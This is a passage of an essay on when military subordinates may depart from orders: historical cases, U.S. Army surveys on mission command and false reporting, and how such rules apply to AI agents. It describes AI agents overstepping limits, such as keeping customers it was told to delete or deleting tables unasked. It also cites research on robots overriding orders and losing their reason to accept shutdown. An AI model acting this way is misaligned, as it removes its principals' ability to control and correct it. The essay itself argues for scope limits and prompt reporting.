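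Meade discovered the move when he rode out to inspect the line. Sickles offered to go back, but the Confederate attack was beginning and Meade judged it too late. He could only adjust the other units and send reinforcements from several corps. Another officer noticed the empty hill and got troops onto it just before the Confederates arrived. Sickles lost a leg, and his corps lost about 4,000 men.

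The presence of Confederates in the woods was a new and serious fact, but Meade was a short ride away and Sickles had time to report it to him. Sickles's departure would have failed the British test of 1909. His silence did the most harm, since Meade might otherwise have stopped him or filled the gap an hour earlier.

Sickles spent the rest of his life arguing that his advance had broken up the attack before it could reach the ridge. James Longstreet, the Confederate general who had led that attack, eventually agreed with him. Most historians, including Edwin Coddington in his study of the campaign, think the new line was too long for one corps and too exposed. Meade wrote mildly in his official report that Sickles had not fully understood his instructions, which made the move a mistake instead of a departure. Sickles was never tried for it, and in 1897 he received the Medal of Honor for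 his conduct that day. He would probably have been treated more harshly if the Union had lost the battle.

#### Kluck before the Marne

In early September 1914, General Alexander von Kluck's First Army was at the western end of the German advance through France. On the night of the 2nd, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff and nephew of the earlier Moltke, radioed that he intended to drive the French south-east, away from Paris. He ordered First Army to follow behind and to one side of the neighbouring Second Army, and to protect the flank of the advance against attack from Paris.

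Kluck was already about a day's march ahead of Second Army. To get behind it, he would have had to stop while the French escaped. He decided that only his army could achieve the aim in the first sentence of the order, so he ignored the task in the second sentence. He crossed the Marne and left a single weakened corps to watch Paris.

On the morning of the 4th he told Moltke by radio that he could not carry out the order and that only his advance could force the French away from Paris. He also asked for reinforcements and news of the other armies. The report was honest, even rude. But it came a day after the move, and messages took many hours to reach Moltke's distant headquarters, so nobody could have stopped him in time.

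By then Moltke had learned that the French were moving troops westward by rail, and a new French army was assembling near Paris. On the 5th that army ran into the corps that Kluck had left behind. Kluck turned back to fight it, which opened a gap of about 50 kilometres between his army and the Second. British and French troops advanced into the gap, and on the 9th the Germans began to retreat.

Kluck's chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, defended the decision after the war. Other writers blame Moltke, who tried to direct seven armies with a few radio messages and had given an order that Kluck could obey only by halting. Both points are fair and count in Kluck's favour. But the order contained a purpose and a precaution, and Kluck followed only the one he preferred. He didn't know what forces were in Paris, and Moltke had told him to guard against them. He could have asked for news of the other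 armies before he crossed the Marne. The defeat alone proves nothing about his judgment, but it exposed the risk he had been told to cover.

#### Sponeck at Kerch

Manstein had twice refused Lieutenant General von Sponeck's requests to withdraw from the eastern Crimea. Sponeck pulled back anyway on 29 December 1941, after the Soviets landed behind him at Feodosia. His one division there, the 46th, marched more than 100 kilometres through snow and ice and escaped, but left much of its heavy equipment behind. The Soviets took the Kerch peninsula and held it until May.

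Given that new fact, and with the division facing encirclement within a day or so, Sponeck's decision is defensible on what he knew. He also told Manstein at once. Manstein ordered him to stop the withdrawal, but the order didn't get through because Sponeck's headquarters had gone off the air. Manstein suspected that Sponeck had arranged this. If he was right, the report loses most of its merit, because Sponeck would have announced the move while making sure that no one could forbid it. Sponeck's operations officer blamed the weather and broken equipment, which is at least as plausible in a Crimean winter.

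Manstein removed General Hans von Sponeck from command. In January 1942 a court-martial at Hitler's headquarters, with Hermann Göring presiding, sentenced him to death. Hitler commuted the sentence to imprisonment, but the SS shot Sponeck in July 1944, after the attempt on Hitler's life.

Manstein wrote in his memoirs that the hasty retreat had left the division unfit to fight and put his whole army in danger, but he also described the case as a tragic conflict between obedience and a commander's own judgment. Eberhard Einbeck titled his 1970 study of the case *Das Exempel Graf Sponeck*, meaning that Hitler had made an example of him. The timing supports Einbeck, because Hitler had just ordered his armies in Russia to stand fast and was dismissing generals who withdrew. The court therefore had a reason to convict Sponeck that had little to do with what he knew on the morning of the 29th.

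## Why armies often fail to follow their own doctrine

Historians remember Nelson, Sickles, Kluck and Sponeck because they departed from their orders in important battles. They seldom record a captain who waits at a ruined bridge for instructions, or one who moves his company without telling anyone. No army appears to have published a count of how often either happens. Shattuck's experiment gives some idea of how well company commanders judge what their superior wants. Otherwise, the best evidence comes from American surveys and interviews about how much freedom leaders think they have and how truthfully they report.

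### What American leaders think of mission command

In April 2019 General Stephen Townsend headed the Training and Doctrine Command, which writes much of the U.S. Army's doctrine and runs its schools. He said that many in the Army found mission command "confusing or insincere". *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command* (Voss, 2019) also quotes General Milley as saying that the Army preached mission command but did not necessarily practise it from day to day. According to Inside Defense, Townsend told an industry audience that an "alarming number" of people in uniform doubted that the Army consistently followed the principles of mission command.

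The Army also surveys its leaders every year, which provides figures rather than phrases such as "many" and "an alarming number." *2015 Center for Army Leadership Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL)* (Riley, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2016) reports the answers of 20,015 uniformed leaders, from sergeants to colonels, who responded between late October and early December 2015.

| What leaders reported in 2015 | Share |
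|---|---|
| Their immediate superior is effective at the principles of mission command | 71–78%, depending on the principle |
| Subordinates can decide how best to do their duties | 76% |
| Subordinates can learn from honest mistakes | 75% |
| Trust among members of their unit is good (active-duty leaders only) | 83% |
| Their immediate superior has involved them in a decision or a plan | 56% |
| Feedback in counselling covers how well they practise mission command | one-third |

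The survey team treats 67% as its benchmark for a good result, so by the Army's own standard leaders had enough freedom and trust. Townsend's remarks sound much gloomier, but they and the survey can both be right. Riley and colleagues note that people rate their own superior more favourably than leaders in general, so a lieutenant can think well of her captain and still believe that the Army as a whole doesn't mean what it teaches. Majors, colonels and senior sergeants also felt trusted more often than junior leaders, who are usually the first to see that an order no longer fits.

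The survey measures opinions, and it asks about the freedom to decide how to do one's duties, which is narrower than the freedom to change the task. A sergeant who may choose his own route to the hill would answer yes, even if his lieutenant would not accept his going somewhere else. About 16% of the people sampled answered an earlier round. If the rate was similar in 2015, the most disillusioned leaders may be missing, and the published margin of error of 2.5 percentage points does not account for that.

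The figures also predate the 2019 manual, so they can't show whether it helped. The survey continued after 2015, and the Center for Army Leadership's *CASAL Survey of Army Leadership Civilian Findings 2016* (2017) covers the Army's civilian employees. No percentages for uniformed leaders were found for those years, though they may well exist.

Critics doubted that a new manual would be enough. Three months after its release, The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) argued that the Army had not openly acknowledged the pressures that wear down soldiers' trust in mission command. War Room (2025), the Army War College's online journal, describes a review of 52 student projects on mission command, in which students named excessive bureaucracy at units' home bases as one obstacle.

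### Routine false reporting

Wong and Gerras's *Lying to Ourselves* (2015) examined how Army bureaucracy affects officers' honesty. Both were former Army officers teaching or researching at the War College. They held discussions with "scores" of officers and some civilians, including captains at two Army bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers at the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. Many began by insisting that they had never knowingly given a false report. After about twenty minutes, they usually began to talk of "fudging" or "checking the box", and then gave examples.

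One captain described squads of nine soldiers who each had to pass an online course. The smartest soldier in each squad took it nine times and printed nine certificates. Another captain had reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, although he knew they would break down if he had to move them. A third, while on deployment, had to give his soldiers quarterly training on preventing sexual assault. He had the platoons gather around their radios, told them not to touch girls, and reported the training as done.

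These officers were misreporting paperwork, but some companies in one battalion came closer to an unreported departure from orders. They fired back at enemy mortars or rockets without an accurate location for the target and without asking permission. People in the battalion knew and said nothing. The companies may have judged the danger to civilians correctly, since they were in a remote area. But a superior who doesn't know that his companies are firing can't keep a patrol or a helicopter out of the line of fire.

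In the other case, a bomb injured a platoon leader and the lieutenant who was replacing him. Their captain had to report how far each man had stood from the blast, so that others could assess possible brain injuries. He falsified one of the distances because he feared that his superiors would evacuate the lieutenant and leave the platoon without a leader. His superiors also wanted the platoon to have a leader. But they might have had another lieutenant to send, or have thought the risk to the lieutenant's brain too high, and the false figure kept them from considering either possibility.

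Officers falsified some reports but not others. One said that people sent reports of enemy contact and requests to evacuate casualties quickly and accurately, because everyone knew what those reports were for. Another was careful with anything his battalion or brigade commander would use, and less careful with figures that went only to a staff. This gives some hope that officers would report departures accurately, since a commander needs those reports at once. However, a senior officer said that some units had stopped reporting enemy contact because they had to produce a PowerPoint account of each contact, which they considered useless. If an army demanded a long written justification for every departure, officers would probably report fewer of them.

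Wong and Gerras claim that most U.S. Army officers routinely lie. Their method can't support "most", because they did not draw a random sample or say how many officers admitted to what, and they kept pressing after the first denials. Their evidence that the practice was common and familiar is much stronger. Officers had little reason to invent stories that discredited themselves, and officers at the Pentagon who received the reports said they knew the data were wrong, one of them because he used to send such data himself. A 1970 War College study had already found that inaccurate reporting was seen as "rampant" at every rank it sampled, from first lieutenant to brigadier general. It is unclear how much has changed since 2015.

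### How impossible requirements produce untrue reports

In 2002 Wong added up all the training that higher headquarters required of company commanders and found that it took 297 days, when only 256 were available. Ten years later the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies preparing for deployment could finish every mandatory task.

Each headquarters adds the requirements it thinks important, and nobody has the job of checking whether the total is possible. A captain who cannot meet them all has to admit it or hide it. One officer told Wong and Gerras that if he admitted it, he would be the only company commander who had truthfully reported 85%, when all the others had somehow managed to do everything. The Army was shrinking at the time, and officers who wanted to stay in it did not want to stand out. So a captain does the tasks he thinks matter and reports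 that he has done them all. His superiors see 100% and have no reason to cut the list, and it is longer the next year.

A hypothetical case illustrates the temptation to lie. Suppose a captain loses 1 point of reputation if he admits a shortfall and 10 if he is caught filing a false report. If inspectors check one report in twenty, he loses an average of 0.5 points by lying, half what he loses by telling the truth. Telling the truth would be better for his reputation only if inspectors checked more than one report in ten, or if his superiors reacted to an admitted shortfall less than half as harshly.

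Wong and Gerras want the Army to verify minor matters by sampling and auditing instead of asking for an officer's signature. They also want leaders to aim for full compliance in every area but accept reports of only 85% in some. More checking alone would make the reports more accurate, but a captain would still have 297 days of training to fit into 256. Wong and Gerras therefore propose that a central authority vet the total load of requirements.

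The calculation leaves out conscience, which ought to stop an officer who believes in honour from signing a false statement. Wong and Gerras attribute its failure to do so to ethical fading, a term from behavioural ethics for the way people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. An officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for a counselling session that never took place, but he has to sign so often that the unease wears off. Ticking a box on a screen is also easier than lying to his commander's face, and he can describe the lie in milder terms, such as "prioritising" or "accepting prudent risk".

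The people who receive the reports also come to assume that the figures are wrong. A captain then gains nothing by taking care over his, and readers can't tell from reports of 100% which units did the training. They can't rely on the reports that matter either, because they can't tell which ones are accurate.

### The case against decentralised command

Other critics blame the doctrine itself, which they think promises too much from leaving decisions to subordinates. *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017), in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, describes mission command as a legacy of the Prussian army's slow communications. A commander today can see and hear a battle from far away, and follow radio signals and cyberattacks that a captain on the ground may not detect.

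They distinguish knowing what is happening from understanding why it is happening and what to do about it. They argue that technology makes the knowledge widely available, but understanding remains rare. The decision should go to whoever understands best, who may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far behind it, provided the decision can arrive in time. Their example is Apollo 13, whose astronauts had to improvise an air filter and relied on engineers on the ground to work out how.

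They also reject the argument that delegation is better because it speeds up decisions. Custer decided quickly at the Little Bighorn and lost, while Fabius Maximus saved Rome from Hannibal by refusing to hurry. Rather than favoring delegation in general, they want commanders to consider how quickly decisions must be made, how complex the problem is, how hard it is to communicate, and what failure would mean politically. A naval captain enforcing a blockade during a nuclear crisis should expect close supervision, even if his judgment is good.

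This is a fair objection to treating delegation as an end in itself, but it is weaker against the 2019 manual than against the 2017 doctrine. Under the current manual, subordinates contact their commander before departing from an order if time permits, so in many cases the person with the wider view already gets to decide. Hill and Niemi's proposal also requires someone to judge who understands the situation best, and the people in dispute will often each think they do.

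*Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) accepts mission command but argues against the belief that an army should decentralise as much as possible. Lythgoe thinks advocates of that belief have misread the German record. In May 1940 Heinz Guderian's armoured corps crossed the Meuse at Sedan with the help of rehearsals, a detailed corps order and a schedule of supporting fire. Friedrich Kirchner, commanding one of its divisions, then pushed on overnight without orders. This was within Guderian's intent, but it left Kirchner in a narrow strip of ground with little more than an infantry brigade and no tanks. The French counterattacked the next morning. Guderian, who was forward with the division when reconnaissance reported the French tanks, hurried back to the crossing and sent armour over the river. It reached the vital ridge just ahead of the French.

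Kirchner's initiative would probably have ended in defeat if his superior, Guderian, had not known where he was and what threat he faced. Guderian learned this by being there, but a commander with several divisions cannot count on being in the right place.

Lythgoe's other case is Israel, which responded to the poor coordination of 1956 by giving divisions and corps more control over their brigades. In 1967, one division in the Sinai improvised as it advanced along the coast, while another made a tightly controlled attack on a fortified position, and both won. This suggests that the change in command helped, but it can't fully explain the victories because Israel's air force had also destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the first morning.

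Lythgoe's best argument is that the commander's intent rests on a forecast, which goes out of date as the battle develops. Defenders of decentralisation expect a shared intent to keep separated units working together, but after a few hours two captains may both be faithful to the same intent and have quite different ideas of what it now requires. Reports let the commander update her picture of the battle, coordinate the units again and issue a fresh intent. Lythgoe therefore describes command as a cycle of coordinating, communicating the intent, allowing initiative and reporting, in which control tightens for an operation such as an air assault and loosens as soon as the need passes.

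Lythgoe finds that junior officers often take any demand for reports as micromanagement. Their reaction is understandable because, from what Wong and Gerras heard, most of the reports they have had to write served no purpose they could see. Commanders make it worse by controlling too much, which Lythgoe blames on distrust, fear of risk and a habit of tightening control when they lack information. He thinks subordinates need more freedom to act when the situation is uncertain.

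### Jamming and the evidence from Ukraine

Defenders of mission command reply that an enemy will attack the communications that central control depends on. Townsend said that orders had to be simple enough for subordinates to carry out without continuous contact with their leaders. Hill and Niemi agree that mission command is the right method for units cut off from their superiors, and object only to making it the rule everywhere.

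The concession is hard to limit, because an officer who asks permission for everything until the radio fails can't then decide well alone. For this reason, Milley said the Army had to practice mission command every day, even on administrative tasks. But jamming stops reports as well as orders. If the captain at Arlen loses his radio, he has a better reason to leave for the ford without permission, though the battalion also loses its chance to warn him that the ford is taken. Messengers and plans agreed in advance can only partly make up for the lost radio.

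Evidence from the war in Ukraine gives modest support to mission command in general and hardly any to the argument from jamming. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, cites Ukrainian and foreign observers who credited mission command for Ukraine's tactical superiority in the early months of the invasion, and contrasts it with Russia's rigid, centralised command. But those observers were explaining a success after the event, and Ukraine's soldiers also differed from Russia's in motivation and knowledge of the ground. The article does not describe how Ukrainian units made decisions when jamming had cut them off.

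### AI decision aids and the pull upwards

Armies are adopting AI systems that combine drone video, satellite images and other data into one picture of the battlefield and suggest what to do. A general who sees the same picture as the captain has less need to rely on the captain's judgment. The Defence Horizon article warns that this may tempt senior leaders to manage every tactical action themselves. It also says AI could have the opposite effect, because a small system carried by a front-line unit can keep working when the link to headquarters fails.

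The U.S. Army has published summaries of thirteen papers on the question, mostly by officers at military schools, and the papers are similarly divided. Stephanie Albanese (2025) thinks shared real-time information may leave much less need for mission command. Salvatore Corrado (2025) describes how mission command could decline without anyone deciding to abandon it. When a subordinate uses his initiative and departs slightly from what his superiors expected, they see it on their screens and feel compelled to step in. After this happens enough times, he trusts them less and stops deciding for himself. Brough McDonald (2025), on the other hand, argues that a common picture helps subordinates act independently because each can see what the others are doing.

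These are arguments and forecasts, not measurements of what commanders do with such systems. The effect of radio on the German divisions that Sigg studied is a precedent, however. Hill and Niemi expect autonomous weapons to push decisions the same way, because a swarm of machines coordinating at its own speed would leave a junior officer no useful moment to intervene.

The British test of 1909 allowed an officer to depart from orders only because of a fact that his superior could not have known. If a drone shows the battalion commander the wrecked bridge at Arlen as soon as the captain sees it, the captain does not meet that test, and the commander can send new orders himself. Officers would have fewer occasions to depart from orders, which would be a gain as long as the link held and the commander was looking. But he has three companies to watch and the brigade on the radio, and he may not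 notice the bridge for ten minutes.

AI advice could also weaken initiative even when superiors don't interfere. People under pressure tend to follow a machine's recommendation without examining it, which researchers call automation bias. A captain whose tablet recommends staying at Arlen may stay, even though the system has no information about the river beyond what he can see.

A shared picture wouldn't replace the captain's report either. The commander would see Company B's marker moving upstream, but he wouldn't know whether the captain was heading for the ford, chasing the enemy guard or lost.

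## Which of these rules suit an AI agent

The shop owner's agent in the first section was told to delete every customer without an email address, but it kept two hundred whom it thought she would not want to lose. A captain who changed his task like this could check his army's manual to see whether he should have asked first and whom he had to tell. AI developers now publish rules on some of the same points, and several writers want people to command agents by intent, as they would officers. But some of the reasons for armies' rules depend on facts about captains that are not true of agents.

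### Proposals to command agents by intent

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) urges the U.S. Department of Defense to treat AI agents as subordinates instead of tools. Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer, runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby. They find and buy underpriced AI hardware and keep working within his intent when he is out of reach. He proposes that half a dozen officers each command a unit of agents for a year. Each unit would have ten people, including a lawyer who sets limits before a mission and an officer who certifies the models. Agents would do everything else. He would start with intelligence and cyber operations and exclude physical force.

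Nichols concedes that he can lose only his own money and that nobody audits him. His experience is some evidence that agents can work from a stated purpose, but he gives no figure for how often they misread it.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, work through an invented case. A commander under fire has to send an unconscious soldier to a field hospital in a driverless vehicle. The vehicle's AI offers three routes, and he picks the one partly under trees. He tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report immediately if its risk of detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the route adds more than 5% to the travel time, it must notify him with a recommendation. The vehicle repeats the mission, the route and the constraints back to him and sets off.

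On the way the vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey. It reports this and drives on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message doesn't get through at first. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the message reaches him partway through the detour.

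These triggers determine in advance which changes the vehicle may simply report and which it must refer to the commander. In a 2020 assessment of mission command for armed robots, Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" on whether shared understanding, intent, mission orders and initiative suit machines. Hepworth and colleagues answer yes to all four, though they limit initiative to set bounds. They agree with Bunker that mutual trust does not apply, because a machine can't trust its commander. But they base their revised answers largely on the story, which explains the idea without testing it, since they wrote the vehicle's good judgment into it.

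The third proposal, from Google DeepMind, covers civilian work, including tasks that one agent passes to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends that each handover specify the agent's role, its resource limits, how often it reports and how much freedom it has. Supervision should depend on the stakes and whether anyone can undo the result. This is also a design, and the paper reports no trial of it.

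### How an agent differs from a captain

Armies relied on subordinates' initiative in large part because communications were slow or broken. An AI agent can usually message its principal in a second. She may take hours to answer, but she can look at the agent's work herself.

An agent also lacks the years of training that officers share with their superiors. It knows a lot about how people usually run shops or write software, but its knowledge of this shop comes only from its instructions, files and stored notes. Longer service together brought no visible benefit in Shattuck's experiment, so long acquaintance may matter less than armies think. But all his subjects had been through the same army's schools, so the experiment can't show how an outsider would have done.

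A principal also can't judge an agent's competence as she would a person's. Nichols points to test results in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a task that takes a person ten seconds. A commander who had watched an officer complete the robotics task would not think to check whether he could do the ten-second one.

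Unlike a soldier, an AI agent cannot be dismissed in disgrace or sent to prison, and every copy of a model has the same faults. These differences matter more for some military rules than for others, so the table gives a verdict on each.

| Rule | Reason in an army | Does the reason hold for an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| State the intent | The order may go out of date before the subordinate has carried it out | Yes, and the agent often knows less about the principal's affairs |
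| Depart only on a fact the issuer lacked | The superior has already allowed for what he knew | Yes, but only inside the authorised scope |
| Ask first if there is time | The superior may know something the subordinate doesn't | Yes, for changes that are hard to undo |
| Act when in doubt | Opportunities close while messages travel | Seldom |
| Report at once to all affected | Other people are still planning around the old order | Yes, with hardly any excuse for delay |
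| The superior stays answerable | He chose to delegate the authority | Yes, although the developer should share the burden |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It reasoned that its models now take more consequential actions and need judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. It organised the document around five values, of which faithfulness to human intent is the foundation.

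The version from a year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives detailed instructions on agents. OpenAI has since replaced it, so it is evidence of the company's approach but not of its current wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new text with the old and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. Deciding whether to depart from an instruction is often a hard case.

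The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 explains the company's reasons at length and relies more on judgment than on fixed rules.

Both documents describe the companies' aims. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. A principal therefore can't treat either document as a description of what her agent will do.

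### State the intent

Armies tell a captain the purpose of his task so he can still be useful when the task no longer makes sense. An agent needs to know the purpose at least as much. If the shop owner had added that her mailing program fails on blank addresses, the agent would have known that keeping the two hundred customers in that list would defeat the purpose. It could have moved them to a second file and told her where they were.

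The idea that an AI system should serve its principal's purpose is older than today's agents. In his 2018 essay *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Researchers now call this intent alignment. The definition leaves out how much the AI knows, so an aligned system can still misunderstand its principal or make a bad plan. The captain who marches to the ford in good faith would count as aligned even if the division had promised the ford to someone else. OpenAI's first value, faithfulness to human intent, is close to Christiano's definition.

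The definition doesn't limit how far a system may go in pursuing what it thinks somebody wants. In 2025 OpenAI set a limit for its models. They had to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, but could not pursue goals that the instructions did not directly state or logically require. If a user was in a dispute with a colleague, the model could suggest what to write but could not message the colleague itself. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. A programmer who asks for one repair probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other faults it notices without necessarily fixing them.

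Under rules like these, a principal who states her purpose gives the agent more discretion. Keeping a second file of telephone customers is plainly reasonable if she has said what the list is for, but it would stretch an instruction that asked only for a deletion.

Armies keep the intent short so that soldiers will remember it, and an AI agent can also lose track of its purpose, because it can lose the beginning of a long task. OpenAI noted in 2025 that when a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the system drops part of it, perhaps without the user's knowledge. The dropped part may include a purpose that the principal mentioned only once, early on, so it is safer for the agent to keep a short statement of the purpose in a separate file. An agent that passes work to other agents also has to pass on the purpose, much as soldiers learn the intent of the commander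 two levels up. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a small misreading can otherwise spread down a chain of agents that carry out their instructions without questioning them.

The backbrief also transfers easily to AI agents. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model lists what it is about to do, including non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, neither of which the user had mentioned. The user can correct those guesses before any money is spent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives a similar example from the current version. A model helping someone compare job offers may use a preference she expressed earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. In 1909 the War Office similarly told officers to separate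 what they knew from what they inferred.

In a backbrief, an agent tells its principal only what it expects to do. The principal can also ask what the agent will do if the plan fails, which neither Army briefing requires. An AI agent can answer that question for ten different failures in a minute.

### Depart only on a fact the issuer lacked

The British test of 1909 ruled out departing from an order only because the subordinate had a better idea, since the superior might have had reasons he hadn't given. The same rule suits an AI agent. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to use an old version of a software component, and the agent finds that a newer one is faster. She very probably knows that newer versions exist, and she may need the old one because a customer's machine can't run anything else. But if the agent finds that the old version contains a security hole announced that morning,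 it has a fact she may not know.

The test is harder to apply outside an army, because an agent often can't tell what its principal knows. A battalion commander has studied his own order, but the shop owner may never have looked at her list, or may know every telephone customer by name. So a new fact is a good reason for the agent to raise the matter with its principal, but a weaker reason to settle it alone.

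*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot a series of orders and sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot doesn't know what she values, but it can estimate this from her orders so far. The researchers proved that if the person is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on a good estimate can serve her better than one that carries out every order literally.

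The advantage depends on how well the robot estimates what the person wants. Suppose a woman who has ordered tea every evening for a month orders coffee because her doctor has told her to stop drinking tea. A robot whose model of her preferences includes taste but not health may treat the order as a slip and confidently bring tea, and more evidence about her tastes won't correct the mistake. Milli and colleagues found that performance worsens when the model leaves out something the person cares about, and concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that such errors can also remove a robot's reason to obey an order to shut down. He argued that shutting down should depend on something simpler than a correct model of human values.

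Milli's robot would fail the British test, because it departs from an order when it thinks the person has made a mistake, even if it knows nothing she doesn't. It also can't ask her whether she meant coffee. Today's agents can ask, so they can catch most such mistakes without overruling anyone.

Developers have since combined the two ideas. Their models infer the purpose but may act on it only within an authorised scope. In 2025 OpenAI wanted the user and the model to agree which sub-goals the model could pursue, what side effects were acceptable and when it had to stop and ask. The model had to keep to this scope with "no exceptions", even when going outside it seemed to be in the user's best interest. If it couldn't finish the task within the scope, it had to ask for a wider one. Every scope also needed a time limit, after which the model would stop until somebody confirmed a new scope.

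This is stricter than mission command. The captain who left his hill for the farm track was right to go outside the task his colonel had given him. An agent with equally good reason to think its principal would want it to look up addresses in the billing system would still have to leave the system alone. Infobae reports that the October 2026 version gives clearer guidance on authorisation, but the report doesn't reproduce the new wording. Anthropic's constitution rules out high-stakes actions that Claude's principals have forbidden or would forbid if asked. That resembles the last British question, but the British test is harder to meet because an officer had to be satisfied that his superior would order the action, not just that he wouldn't forbid it.

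The stricter rule is right for agents. A principal can limit an agent's scope by withholding a password, whatever the agent infers about her wishes. An agent that turns out to need the password can usually ask for it, while a captain who needs a road outside his sector at six in the morning may have nobody to ask.

### Ask first if there is time

The ford calculation applies directly to an agent choosing between acting and asking. Like a subordinate, the agent should act at once if pG(1−q) is greater than (1−p)L.

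Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a slow program faster and goes to lunch. The agent considers two changes. For each, it is 95% sure that she would want the change (p), and the gain if she does (G) is 10. The program will still be slow when she comes back, so the chance that the opportunity survives until she replies (q) is 0.99. The first change is rewriting a function. The project keeps every earlier version of its code, so she can undo the rewrite in a minute, and the loss if the agent is wrong (L) is 0.5. The second is deleting a database table that the program no longer seems to use. There is no backup, and another department may rely on the table, so L is 100.

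| Change | Loss if wrong (L) | Value of acting at once | Value of asking first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the function | 0.5 | 9.475 | 9.405 | Act and report |
| Deleting the table | 100 | 4.5 | 9.405 | Ask |

The agent is equally sure of both changes, so the loss alone makes the difference. With these values of p, G and q, acting is better when L is below 1.9. The agent needs to be 83% sure before it rewrites the function unasked, and 99.9% sure before it deletes the table. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, so nobody should rely on an agent's own estimate of 99.9%.

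L is low for the rewrite only if the programmer hears about it. Otherwise she may discover a month later, after other people have built on the function, that it gives wrong results. If that raises L to 20, acting at once is worth only 8.5, and the agent should have asked. So an agent has a good case for changing things without permission only if it also reports the changes.

The formula leaves out the fact that each question interrupts somebody. If an interruption counts as a loss of 0.2 to the programmer, the break-even value of L rises from 1.9 to 5.9. Frequent questions also get worse answers. Tomašev and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and expect people who receive too many requests to approve them without looking. OpenAI gave the same reason in 2025 for not making the scope so narrow that a user must confirm trivial steps. Marquet ran the same risk by saying "Very well" fifty times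 a day.

An agent can often avoid the choice by making the action easier to undo. If it renames the table instead of deleting it, anyone who needs the table can get it back in a minute, and L might fall from 100 to 1. Acting at once is then slightly better than asking. In OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model clearing out a user's email suggests archiving old promotions instead of deleting them, and offers to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. OpenAI also recommended backups and trial runs before irreversible steps.

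Anthropic's constitution similarly says that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask its question and keep working meanwhile, or make its choices clear and reversible. Claude should take special care before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. Tomašev and colleagues apply the same distinction to failures. A system may automatically hand a failed task to another agent if nobody has suffered lasting harm, but it should stop or call a person if the task is critical and irreversible.

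The British rule that an officer with enough time must wait for a reply is too strict for an agent's small, reversible changes. For other changes, it suits agents better than officers, because agents' principals are much easier to reach.

### Act when in doubt

The military rule that favors action over inaction suits an AI agent least. The U.S. Army tells an unsure subordinate to act if he can do so within the commander's intent, and German regulations treated inaction as worse than a mistaken choice of means. These rules are meant for situations in which the enemy is moving and the superior's information is old. The shop owner's list will be the same tomorrow, and she can look at it herself. If the agent does nothing and tells her why, she loses only a few hours.

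The developers' rules depend on what kind of doubt the agent has. In 2025, OpenAI wanted its models in ordinary conversations to make a safe guess, state their assumptions and avoid trivial questions. When a model was acting through tools and couldn't tell what the user wanted, it had to err on the side of caution and minimize expected irreversible harm. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI still expected models to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling the effects of their actions.

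The U.S. Army wants initiative because many small acts by different officers add up. The acts of a thousand copies of one agent also add up, but the copies may all misread an instruction the same way, which is a further reason for caution. Suppose a thousand shops use the same agent, which has a 95% chance of reading a certain kind of instruction correctly and damages the shop's customer list if it gets one wrong. If the copies' mistakes were independent, about 50 shops would have a damaged list. If every copy reads the instruction the same way, there is a 95% chance that no list is damaged and a 5% chance that all of them are.

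Independent and shared mistakes both damage 50 lists on average, but the harm can be very different. Suppose the firm that supplies the agent can repair up to a hundred lists at a cost of 0.5 each, and every list beyond that costs 20. Independent mistakes then cost about 25 in total, while shared mistakes cost about 900 on average. Real copies fall in between, because each shop words its instruction differently. Still, an agent that weighs only the harm to its own shop will act too readily. Anthropic's constitution notes that consistent mistakes compound across copies, and lists this as one way Claude's position differs from a human professional's.

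The military rule does suit some agents. An agent that is halfway through moving a company's records to a new system may do more harm by stopping than by finishing. So might the driverless vehicle at the fallen tree, which was carrying a soldier who needed surgery. Nichols is mainly concerned with units that an enemy has cut off. He wants them to run smaller models on their own machines, because an agent that relies on a distant data centre stops working when the connection fails. In all these cases the principal can foresee the difficulty, so she can decide beforehand what the agent should do if it can't reach her. Pilots have such instructions for radio failure, and German battalion commanders had them for withdrawals in 1916.

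In Hepworth and colleagues' story, the commander says when the vehicle must notify him but not whether it must wait for an answer or what it should do if the message fails. The vehicle guesses well, but one more sentence in the order would have made the guess unnecessary.

### Report at once to all affected

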